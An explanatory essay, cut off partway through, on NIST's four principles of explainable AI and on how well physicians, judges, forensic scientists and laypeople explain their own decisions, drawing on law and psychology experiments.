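# Human Experts' Explanations of Their Own Judgments as a Benchmark for Explainable AI

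## What NIST asked of AI explanations and found lacking in people

Explainable AI is the area of artificial intelligence research concerned with systems that can give reasons for their outputs. Much of the demand for it comes from decisions that can change a person's life, such as a medical diagnosis, a loan or a jail sentence. Human experts who make these decisions are also expected to explain them, so their explanations are an obvious benchmark for a machine's. The comparison is useful only if someone has checked how good the human explanations are.

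Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set out four standards for the explanations that AI systems give, then applied the same standards to people. Their report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a draft in August 2020 and in final form in September 2021. Physicians, judges, lawyers and forensic scientists often have to explain their judgments, and they asked how well such explanations would meet the standards. After reviewing the psychological literature, they concluded that people's explanations of their own judgments are "largely unreliable".

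Phillips and colleagues looked only at explanations that people give of their own judgments ("why did you arrive at this conclusion?") and left out explanations of outside events ("why is the sky blue?"). Their verdict therefore applies to a doctor explaining why she diagnosed a tumour, but not to a doctor explaining how a tumour spreads.

### The four principles and a refused loan

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it. For a loan application, the output is the decision to approve or deny, and the process includes the design of the bank's scoring system and the data that went into it.

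NIST's *explanation* principle requires only that the system supply some evidence or reason, regardless of quality. A letter that attributes a decision to the applicant's income would satisfy it, as would one that cites something irrelevant, such as the phase of the moon.

The *meaningful* principle requires that the intended audience understand the explanation, and different audiences need different things from it. When NIST announced a draft of the report in August 2020, it gave the example of a loan application, where a software designer might use the explanation to improve the system, while the applicant might want to know why the bank turned her down. A table of the scoring system's weights could be useful to the designer but meaningless to the applicant.

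*Explanation accuracy* requires an explanation to correctly reflect what produced the output. If the letter gives income as the reason, but the score fell because the applicant had recently moved house, the letter fails this requirement however clear it is. Phillips and colleagues allow for some brevity. A short explanation can leave out a good deal and still suit its reader, while a complete one may be too technical for anyone but a specialist, so accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict.

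The last principle, *knowledge limits*, requires a system to operate only under the conditions its builders designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A credit-scoring system built on the records of salaried employees may receive an application from a farmer with one harvest a year, or it may receive a familiar kind of application but produce a score too uncertain to act on. In both cases the system should flag the problem instead of refusing the loan. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* quotes the draft's statement that a system with insufficient confidence in its decision "should not supply a decision to the user".

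Lenders in the United States already have a legal duty close to the accuracy principle, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on refusals, a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The duty to make those reasons understandable is much weaker. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can cite "length of residence" or "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with creditworthiness.

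Under the same rules, the reasons for a decision are harder to establish when a person makes it. A lender that uses a scoring system can calculate them. One method the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The lender cannot do this for a loan officer who decides by judgment. The rules then tie the stated reasons to the factors in the file that the officer actually reviewed, but if the officer reviewed ten factors and only two affected the decision, the bank has to rely on the officer to say which two.

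### Three distinctions

The first distinction is between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives reasons that show a conclusion to be acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* similarly separates "normative" reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from "motivating" reasons, which guided the person who acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a man called Galahad, who is busy with a pointless activity that he wrongly thinks will serve his indefensible ends. His beliefs and desires explain what he is doing, but nothing justifies it. A decision can also have a justification that does not explain it, for example if a loan officer refuses an applicant because he dislikes her accent, then points to debts so large that any bank would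 have refused her.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), a work of political philosophy, gives one reason the applicant should care how the refusal came about even if it was justified. A "mere justification" addresses whether the decision was permissible, but not how and why it was made, which people also need to know to judge whether someone used power over them properly. This need may be greatest when the decision was not justified at all. The loan officer's story about the debts meets NIST's broad definition because it is "reasoning related to" the outcome, so only the accuracy principle rules it out.

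An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. AI researchers usually call an explanation "faithful" if it meets NIST's accuracy principle. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their example, a text generator learns from explanations written by people and then adds explanations to another model's decisions. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its explanations reflect how the decisions were made. They worry that a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, could take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. "Age of automobile" has the opposite problem, since it may be faithful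 and still sound absurd.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would not have needed it. Comparing a model's explanations with human ones has a similar limit. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common ways of scoring the plausibility of explanations from language models, the AI systems that generate text. Researchers either ask people to rate the explanations or check how closely they match explanations that people wrote. A close match shows that the model explains itself the way a person would, but it doesn't show whether the person's explanation is faithful, which is the question NIST raised.

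NIST's report opens with a story about one author's father, who had cancer. His oncologist won his trust by describing the disease and the treatment options in terms he could understand. The explanation was plausible, and by the meaningful principle it was excellent. But the story doesn't show whether the reasons the oncologist gave were the ones behind the recommendation, and the father had no way to find out.

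Finally, NIST distinguishes decision accuracy, whether a system's decision is correct, from explanation accuracy, whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached it. Phillips and Przybocki (2020), in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, a forerunner of the larger report, call the two independent. Suppose a system correctly identifies an object on the road as a car and explains that the object is the right size and has four wheels. If the system actually matched the object to a model of car in its training data, the explanation is false even though the decision is right. Conversely, a bank may confuse a loan applicant with someone of the same name who once defaulted, refuse the loan, and state the default as its reason. This explanation is faithful even though the decision is wrong, and it is very useful to the applicant because she can show that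 the default was not hers.

Even specialists can confuse an explanation's accuracy with its plausibility. In their list of principles, Phillips and Przybocki define explanation accuracy as explanations that are "understandable, meaningful, and acceptable to individual users", which is close to a definition of plausibility. Their discussion of the principle does ask for a true account of how the system reached its answer, and the 2021 report corrected the definition.

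Problems with measuring faithfulness have been harder to fix. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected perfect faithfulness to be a "unicorn", since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which kinds of cases. It seems right to ask the same about a doctor's or a judge's explanation.

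### How people did

Phillips and colleagues found people weaker on some of the four principles than on others. People can produce many kinds of explanations, but having to put a judgment into words can interfere with making it. As people gain expertise, the processes behind their judgments also seem to become more automatic and therefore harder to describe. Phillips and colleagues compare this with the trade-off that many researchers suspect in AI between a system's accuracy and its explainability.

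NIST judged whether human explanations are meaningful by asking whether an audience draws the conclusion the speaker intended, and whether its members agree with each other about what that conclusion is. It concluded that people fail this test, based on research into forensic scientists' evidence to juries, which found most types of explanation misleading or prone to confusion.

Phillips and colleagues judge human explanations most harshly on faithfulness, which they assessed by whether an explanation reflected the mental processes behind the decision, regardless of its coherence or quality. On their reading of the psychological experiments, people readily report reasons for their decisions, but these reports do not reliably match the processes that produced them. People often seem to decide first and find reasons afterwards, which psychologists call rationalisation, and they are largely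 unaware of doing it. Phillips and colleagues stress that people can still be highly accurate at a task when they are unable to say how they do it.

People did best on knowledge limits, where Phillips and colleagues credit them with some insight, though limited. Most people, including experts, are poor at estimating their own ability, especially relative to other people's. But their confidence in a single decision helps predict whether it is right, and they often notice their own errors without being told.

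"Largely unreliable" is therefore a fair summary of their findings on faithfulness, but somewhat too strong for the rest. In their closing section they write more carefully that people show "only limited ability to meet the principles".

### Why NIST wanted the comparison

Phillips and colleagues give a reason to measure people's explanations even though people explain themselves poorly. Some people think society should hold machines to a much higher standard than humans, and others think it is enough for a machine to be as good as a human. Phillips and colleagues do not take a side, but they point out that "as good as" has no meaning until someone has measured the human. NIST is a measurement agency, but in 2020 it had little to measure explanations with. Jonathon Phillips, the lead author, said in NIST's announcement of the draft, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are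 for explainability."

Comparing AI with people also had a practical purpose. People and AI systems increasingly make decisions together, and earlier work by Phillips had found that the combination can be more accurate than either alone. He hoped for something similar with explanations. If some parts of an AI system can produce better explanations than a person can, and the person does better elsewhere, a designer who knows the strengths and weaknesses of both could use each for what it does well.

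NIST judges human explanations most harshly on faithfulness, but it cites little evidence there about the professions it named. The passage on faithfulness cites ten works. Most are general psychology, and most of the evidence comes from laypeople in laboratories, though one experiment, with jam and tea, took place in a marketplace. Only one title concerns forensic work, on the identification of faces, and none mentions physicians, judges or lawyers. A year and a half earlier, Phillips and Przybocki had treated professional explanations as a standard for AI, writing that AI systems would ideally follow the same best practices as forensic facial examiners, who prepare detailed reports and explain in court how they reached their conclusions.

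The laboratory results might understate or overstate how faithfully professionals explain their decisions, and it is hard to say which. Professionals make the same kind of decision repeatedly, often with agreed criteria available, which could make their reasons more faithful than a shopper's. But if expertise makes judgment more automatic, an experienced doctor may have less access to her own reasoning than a student. To find out, researchers would need to compare the reasons that doctors, judges and forensic examiners state with the decisions they actually make.

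## Why physicians, judges and forensic scientists must give reasons

Whether a professional's explanation is faithful matters more for some purposes than for others. Explaining takes time, so most decisions don't require an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the profession expects this only of new doctors. In their account, society demands an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision maker, knowing about a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one.

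They also conclude that people who demand an explanation under the law typically want to know whether and how certain factors affected the decision. Only a faithful explanation can show this. Their conclusion fits discrimination suits, where an employer may have to show that race played no part in a dismissal. It fits doctors and judges less well, because they can often meet their legal duties with a sound justification.

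### Physicians

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that a jury should decide whether a surgeon ought to have told his patient about a risk of paralysis. The patient, nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury, had an operation on his spine in 1959 for pain between his shoulder blades. About one such operation in a hundred leads to paralysis, but the surgeon did not tell him this. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs.

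Most American courts at the time judged disclosure by what doctors customarily told their patients. The D.C. Circuit instead asked what a patient needs to know to make a choice, mainly the treatment's hazards, the alternatives, and what is likely to happen without treatment. A doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk because she thought most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and lack of oxygen caused severe injury. The judges held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients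 aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. They added that a doctor does not fulfil this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". This point is close to NIST's meaningful principle.

The items on these lists are all facts about the treatment, not about the doctor's thinking. A surgeon who recommends an operation because he enjoys performing it has done his duty if he properly describes the risks and alternatives. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* goes further by making the doctor responsible for explaining why she considers one option medically preferable, but a doctor with some other motive can still make the medical case. Montgomery's obstetrician had testified that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. Lady Hale, one of the judges, thought this looked less like a medical judgment than a belief that vaginal birth was morally better. The court did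 not have to decide which it was, because the obstetrician should have disclosed the risk in either case.

Doctors also have some freedom over which alternatives to mention. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who came to hospital twice with chest pains. He was not in pain when she saw him, and she had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after his second discharge. The court held that a doctor need not mention a treatment she considers unreasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. It rejected his family's argument that a court should decide which alternatives were reasonable enough to discuss. A doctor can therefore narrow the options without explaining how she did it, even though this step may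 take most of her expertise.

Professional guidance goes further than the law here. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them in *Good Medical Practice* (2024) to be willing to explain their reasons "for the options you offer (and the options you don't)".

A doctor who fails to disclose a risk is liable only if the risk comes about and harms the patient, and the patient shows that disclosure would have led to a different decision. The D.C. Circuit judged this last point by what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because it thought the patient's own testimony "hardly represents more than a guess", perhaps coloured by the injury. Both courts also excuse doctors from disclosure in emergencies and when the information itself would seriously harm the patient.

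Doctors owe colleagues, insurers and regulators a second kind of explanation, the medical record. US hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must follow the rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2020) or risk losing their Medicare payments. Their records must contain information to "justify admission and continued hospitalization" and to "support the diagnosis". The eCFR's *Condition of participation* similarly requires one kind of outpatient facility to record enough information to "justify the diagnosis and treatment". Both rules require justification in the strict sense. The GMC says that British records should usually include items such as clinical findings, treatments, the information shared with the patient and the decisions made, but it does not list the reasons for those decisions. If a patient sues years later,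 the doctor may therefore have to reconstruct her reasons from notes that don't include them.

### Judges

A judge owes reasons first to the losing party, who must decide whether to appeal, then to the appeals court, and then to people in later cases. US federal courts have one of the more detailed rules for criminal sentencing. Under the United States Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the judge must state the reasons for a sentence in open court. If the sentence falls outside the range in the official guidelines, which are now advisory, she must also give the specific reason in writing. The court sends a record of the reasons to the commission that writes the guidelines, which can use it to revise its advice.

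A judge's reasons can be very short. In 2007 the US Supreme Court reviewed a 33-month sentence for perjury, at the bottom of the guideline range. The defendant had asked for a shorter sentence because of his poor health, his fear of retaliation in prison, and a military career of more than 25 years with 35 medals and other awards. The sentencing judge listened to these arguments, then said only that the range was not "inappropriate" and that 33 months was "appropriate". The Supreme Court found this sufficient. It accepted that the judge might have added that the defendant's circumstances were not different enough from those of other perjurers, but thought it clear from the record that "this, or similar, reasoning" lay behind the sentence. Justice Stevens thought the judge's failure to mention the military service was a serious omission, but still voted to uphold the sentence.

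An appeals court can overturn a sentence because the judge gave no explanation for it. Criminal Legal News, in *District Court's Failure to Offer Explanation for Its Sentence Constitutes Plain Error*, reports a 2020 case in which the federal appeals court in New York sent a defendant back for resentencing for this reason. The same court has, however, excused judges who adopted the probation officer's report on the defendant, if the defendant did not object at the time and the facts in the report were enough to support the sentence. Clausen, in a law review article, complained that appeals courts were affirming sentences even though the judges had violated their duty to give reasons. A court that looks for support in the probation officer's report is checking whether the sentence has a justification, but it may never learn which facts led the judge to impose it.

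In Europe, judges' duty to give reasons comes from the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights summarised the case law in *Taxquet c. Belgique* (2010). Professional judges must state the grounds for their decisions clearly enough. They need not answer every argument, but they must address the essential issues. Giving reasons protects the rights of the defence and shows the parties that the court has heard them, which makes them more willing to accept the result.

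### Why juries need not explain

A Belgian court tried Richard Taxquet and several others before a jury for the murder of a politician and an attempted murder. The jury answered 32 questions, only four of which concerned Taxquet. It answered "yes" to all four and gave no reasons.

Several governments joined the case to defend juries. The Irish government argued that jurors could not give reasons without losing the secrecy of their deliberations. The French government argued that jurors decide by personal conviction, which the law does not ask them to explain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention two further arguments from the American literature. The first is that jurors who had to explain their verdict in public might choose a popular verdict over a legally correct one. The second is that if people could challenge jurors' reasons, trials would take longer and the public would lose confidence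 in the results.

In Taxquet v. Belgium, the European Court of Human Rights left the choice of a jury system to each country and held that the Convention does not require jurors to give reasons. The accused and the public must still be able to understand the verdict, for example from the judge's directions to the jury or from precise questions for it to answer. In an earlier case against France, the jury had answered 768 questions about the defendant, and the court thought this made up for the lack of reasons. The four questions about Taxquet were too vague for him to know which evidence the jury had relied on to convict him, so his trial was unfair. Belgium had to pay him €4,000, according to the Law Gazette. By then it had already changed its law, and its juries' convictions now come with a statement of the main reasons.

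Under this test, the accused can learn how a reasonable jury could have convicted him. But the judge writes the questions and directions before the jury deliberates, so they cannot show how this jury reasoned.

In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives a more general account of why some decision makers stay silent. He argues that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. Suppose a judge shortens a sentence because the defendant has small children to look after. Her reason covers every defendant with small children, including some she has not thought about, such as one who used his children to carry drugs. By giving it, she commits herself to treating it as a reason in those cases too, and other people may come to rely on it. The commitment is provisional, so she can treat the drug carrier differently, but she will have to say why, and that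 further reason will also commit her.

Schauer considers this commitment a real drawback of giving reasons, and sometimes a good argument for withholding them. A judge who cannot foresee the next case may prefer to decide the present one without binding herself. The argument also helps explain why juries are an exception, since a jury disbands after one case and has no later cases in which to keep a commitment. The argument applies even if the stated reason is not faithful. If a judge cites the defendant's small children but really shortened the sentence because the defendant reminded her of her brother, she has still committed herself to giving weight to small children in later cases.

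### Forensic scientists

A fingerprint examiner who testifies owes the court and the opposing side an explanation. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony in federal courts to help the court or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The rulemakers added this wording because many judges had been letting juries decide whether the requirements were met. Their notes warn forensic experts not to claim complete certainty if their method is subjective, and require a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion.

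A judge can exclude an expert's opinion if the explanation is inadequate. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, industrial chemicals he had been exposed to at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The US Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to admit their opinions because the gap between the data and the conclusion was too wide. It held that a judge need not accept an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's word. This principle also applies to forensic experts.

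Under Rule 705, an expert can give her opinion and her reasons in court without first describing the underlying facts or data, but the other side can make her disclose those facts or data in cross-examination. In federal criminal cases, the defence can also ask before trial for a statement of her opinions and "the bases and reasons for them".

Of the three professions, forensic science has rules that come closest to requiring a faithful explanation. Suppose a fingerprint examiner declares a match because a detective told him that the suspect had confessed, then finds and lists the matching ridges. His opinion should fail Rule 702 even if the prints do match, because he didn't reach it by the method he describes. However, the judge learns how the examiner reached his opinion mainly from the examiner himself.

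### What the law requires of automated decisions

Since 2018, the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has given people a right to some explanation of automated decisions. If a company makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not understand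 them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the assessor objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the assessor's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

The words "actually applied" effectively require faithfulness, which is more than *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* requires of a doctor. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a useful explanation should be able to show whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, which is very close to the court's suggestion. They note that an engineer can find this out by changing the input and running the system again, without examining its internal workings.

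Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to decisions that people make with the help of AI. It covers most systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. If such a decision has a significant adverse effect on someone, they can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The original start date was August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Since Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect until those duties start.

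In the United States, a committee of the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the draft, a party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness must show that the output meets the reliability standards of Rule 702. Simple scientific instruments are exempt. The rule could not take effect before December 2027 because of the steps that remain in federal rulemaking. The draft covers the reliability of the output but does not require an explanation of how the machine produced it, and the opposing side could not cross-examine the machine.

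### Which purposes need a faithful explanation

These duties serve five main purposes: consent, appeal, finding errors, consistency and respect. To consent, a patient mostly needs true and understandable information about her options, and a sound medical case for the one the doctor recommends. The doctor's private motives matter if they distort the recommendation, for example because a clinic pays him for each operation. The GMC therefore requires doctors to be open about any interests that may affect the treatment they propose. These interests are easier to check than a doctor's account of his thinking.

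Appeals can usually proceed on a justification as well, since the higher court mainly checks whether the law and the facts support the result. A justification is not enough when the complaint is that the decision maker relied on something forbidden. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), two jurors reported that a third had argued for a guilty verdict because the defendant was Mexican. American courts normally refuse to hear evidence about what jurors said to each other, but the US Supreme Court made an exception because the complaint was about the juror's actual reason, and other evidence against the defendant could not answer it.

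Explanations most clearly need to be faithful when their purpose is to find errors. Suppose a doctor sends a young man home and writes that his heart tracing was normal, when she actually ruled out a heart attack because of his age. A colleague who reviews the case will check the tracing and find nothing wrong, and the doctor will make the same mistake with the next young patient. A justification like hers can reveal only errors in the reasons she wrote down, such as a misread tracing.

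It is less clear whether consistency requires judges to give the reasons that actually led to their decisions. If consistency means that judges should stand by the reasons they have given, as Schauer describes, a justification they stand by is enough. But a lawyer may also use a judge's stated reasons to predict what she will do next, and unfaithful reasons will mislead him unless she starts to follow them.

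People disagree most about what respect requires. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* based the doctor's duty on the patient's dignity, and accepted information about the treatment as enough. Justice Stevens cared about what a judge says at sentencing partly because a defendant who believes he was treated fairly is more likely to reform. A plausible explanation might have that effect whether or not it is faithful. According to the democratic argument that a "mere justification" is not enough, people are also owed the truth about how and why someone used power over them. Respect at least rules out giving reasons that the speaker knows are false. It is harder to say what respect requires of an honest doctor or judge who is wrong about her own reasons, since neither she nor her listener would know she was wrong.

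## What experiments show about people's knowledge of their own reasons

To test whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher needs an independent way of knowing what caused the decision. Psychologists have mostly either changed something in the situation and checked whether people noticed its effect on them, or collected many decisions from one person and calculated which factors influenced those decisions. The first method has produced most of the evidence against self-knowledge, and the second has recently produced some of the best evidence for it.

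### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a study published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked whether it had affected them.

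In one of a series of small studies by Nisbett and Wilson, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. In another study, students made the opposite mistake. They read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said that it increased the impact.

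In the most informative study, women read a file on a candidate for a post at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things in the file, including the candidate's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each of the five things had influenced each rating. For intelligence, the correlation between their reports and the true effects was 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so the reports were poor guides to the true effects. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such things would influence their ratings. They gave much the same answers as the readers and were also accurate only about intelligence.

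Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their reactions by working out what would plausibly cause them, not by looking inward. People explain their judgments of intelligence correctly because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. But they don't mention that the stockings they preferred were on the right, because they have no theory that stockings look better in that position.

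These studies have several weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics who reanalysed the data on the job applicant found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. The results are also averages over groups. If 20% of students say "Tide" after learning the word pair and 10% say it without learning the pair, about half of the 20% would have said it anyway, and their explanations may be true.

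Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute what the stockings study shows. People usually inspect a row of goods from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new one unless it is worse. If all the pairs are identical, she chooses the last. She is right to say that she chose by quality and not by position, since position only determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same experiment, similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

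This is a good defence of introspection, but a weaker defence of the shopper's explanation. A counterfactual test of an explanation changes one feature of a case to see whether the decision changes, and then whether the explanation mentions that feature. If the researchers had swapped the first and last pairs, many shoppers would have picked the other pair, and none would have mentioned the order. A loan officer might likewise read four equally good applications and approve only the last. He may honestly report that he compared them on their merits, but the other three applicants would want to know that the order mattered.

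### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) presented a way to detect when an individual person gives a false explanation. The experimenter showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

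Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including every swap they later claimed to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. The similarity of the faces made little difference, but participants with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more swaps.

Most participants who missed a swap then gave reasons for their choice. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described their original choice, for example saying that the woman smiled when the picture in their hand showed a solemn one. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. When Johansson and colleagues described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted it.

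The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons that cannot have produced their choice, and that these reasons can sound as good as any others, but it does not show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. A participant who trusts the experimenter and is looking at the wrong photograph has little chance of giving a true answer. Because explanations of swapped and real choices were so alike, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are mostly invented too, but they call this a "radical reading" of their results. They also had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if asked to look for them.

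The same group later swapped jams shoppers had just tasted and teas they had just smelled. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, many people miss such changes even when researchers account for how attentive and engaged they are. None of these participants had much reason to remember their choice. A doctor would probably notice if someone swapped her diagnosis a minute later, but if her file misrecorded a routine decision from years ago, she might well defend the recorded version when explaining it.

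### Brain scans and lie detection

NIST also based its harsh verdict on a neuroscience finding that signs of a decision can appear in the brain up to ten seconds before the person is aware of it. The finding comes from *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). Participants lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose between a left and a right button and pressed it at once, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They placed 89% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

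The researchers trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses. Two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one towards the back, held some information about the choice seven seconds before the participant made it. Because the scanner's signal lags behind the activity it measures, the researchers estimated that the actual lead time was up to ten seconds.

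The program's predictions from these regions were right between 50% and about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The brain might have already decided, but a slight leaning towards one side would produce the same result. The researchers said in a press release carried by the German science news service idw that they did not know where the final decision was made or whether it could still be reversed.

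The experiment has little to do with explanations, because the participants had no reason to choose left over right and so had no reason to report, correctly or incorrectly. Newell and Shanks discussed research on movements only briefly, partly because it is unclear in such experiments what people are deciding and what information they use. Even if a doctor's choice of a drug begins in her brain before she is aware of it, the choice may still depend on the patient's kidney function, as she says it does.

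Experiments on lie detection give some support to NIST's concern that putting a judgment into words can spoil it. People usually do badly when asked outright whether someone is lying. NIST cites experiments in which they did better on categorisation tasks that revealed their judgment indirectly. But these experiments compared two ways of giving a judgment, and neither required an explanation.

### Whether having to explain changes the judgment

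Other researchers have tested more directly how explaining a judgment affects the judgment itself. A teacher who grades an essay can use a rule to weigh its reasoning and style, or she can remember similar essays and give a similar grade. A rule is easier to put into words, so a teacher who expects to explain her grades might rely more on rules. This should make her more accurate if a simple rule fits the task, and less accurate if it doesn't.

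In one experiment, people who expected to explain how they reached their judgments were more accurate than people who were accountable only for their results, but only in tasks where they could add up the separate pieces of information in a case. In another, filming people as they learned to sort objects into categories made them worse at it when no simple rule separated the categories, probably because they kept trying out rules. Accountability can also lead people to use more of the information in front of them, including the irrelevant parts.

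Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, measured both how accurately people judged and how they reached their judgments. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate the toxicity of drawn bugs from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The effects of these features multiplied, so remembering earlier bugs worked better than adding up the features. One group had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgments in writing, well enough for a stranger to reproduce them, without knowing in advance which 20. Another group had to say how much poison each feature contributed, and a third explained nothing.

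All three groups did equally well, and those who explained themselves were no more likely to use a rule. In the second experiment, with 110 people, the features simply added up, so justification should have helped. Its only effect was to make people slightly less confident in the judgments they had just justified.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments may have overstated the benefit of explaining one's judgments, because being held accountable for results could have worsened the comparison group's performance. They also concede that 20 justifications may have been too few to change anyone's habits. Their participants were beginners, whereas NIST was worried about experts whose skill has become automatic. The clearest lesson for professionals may be that the quality of people's justifications had almost no relation to the accuracy of their estimates.

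### Reports of how people chose a home or a film

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) presents the best evidence that people often do know how they decided. It reports five studies with a total of 1,144 participants.

Each participant first makes 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table describes both homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants are told to pay attention to how they choose, but not that they will have to report it.

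Afterwards, participants say how much they cared about each attribute (their stated weights). They also say whether they used each of three shortcuts: deciding by a single attribute, treating every attribute they cared about as equally important, or noting which home was better on an attribute but not by how much.

The researchers then work out from the 100 choices how the participant actually decided. In the fullest model, the value of a home is

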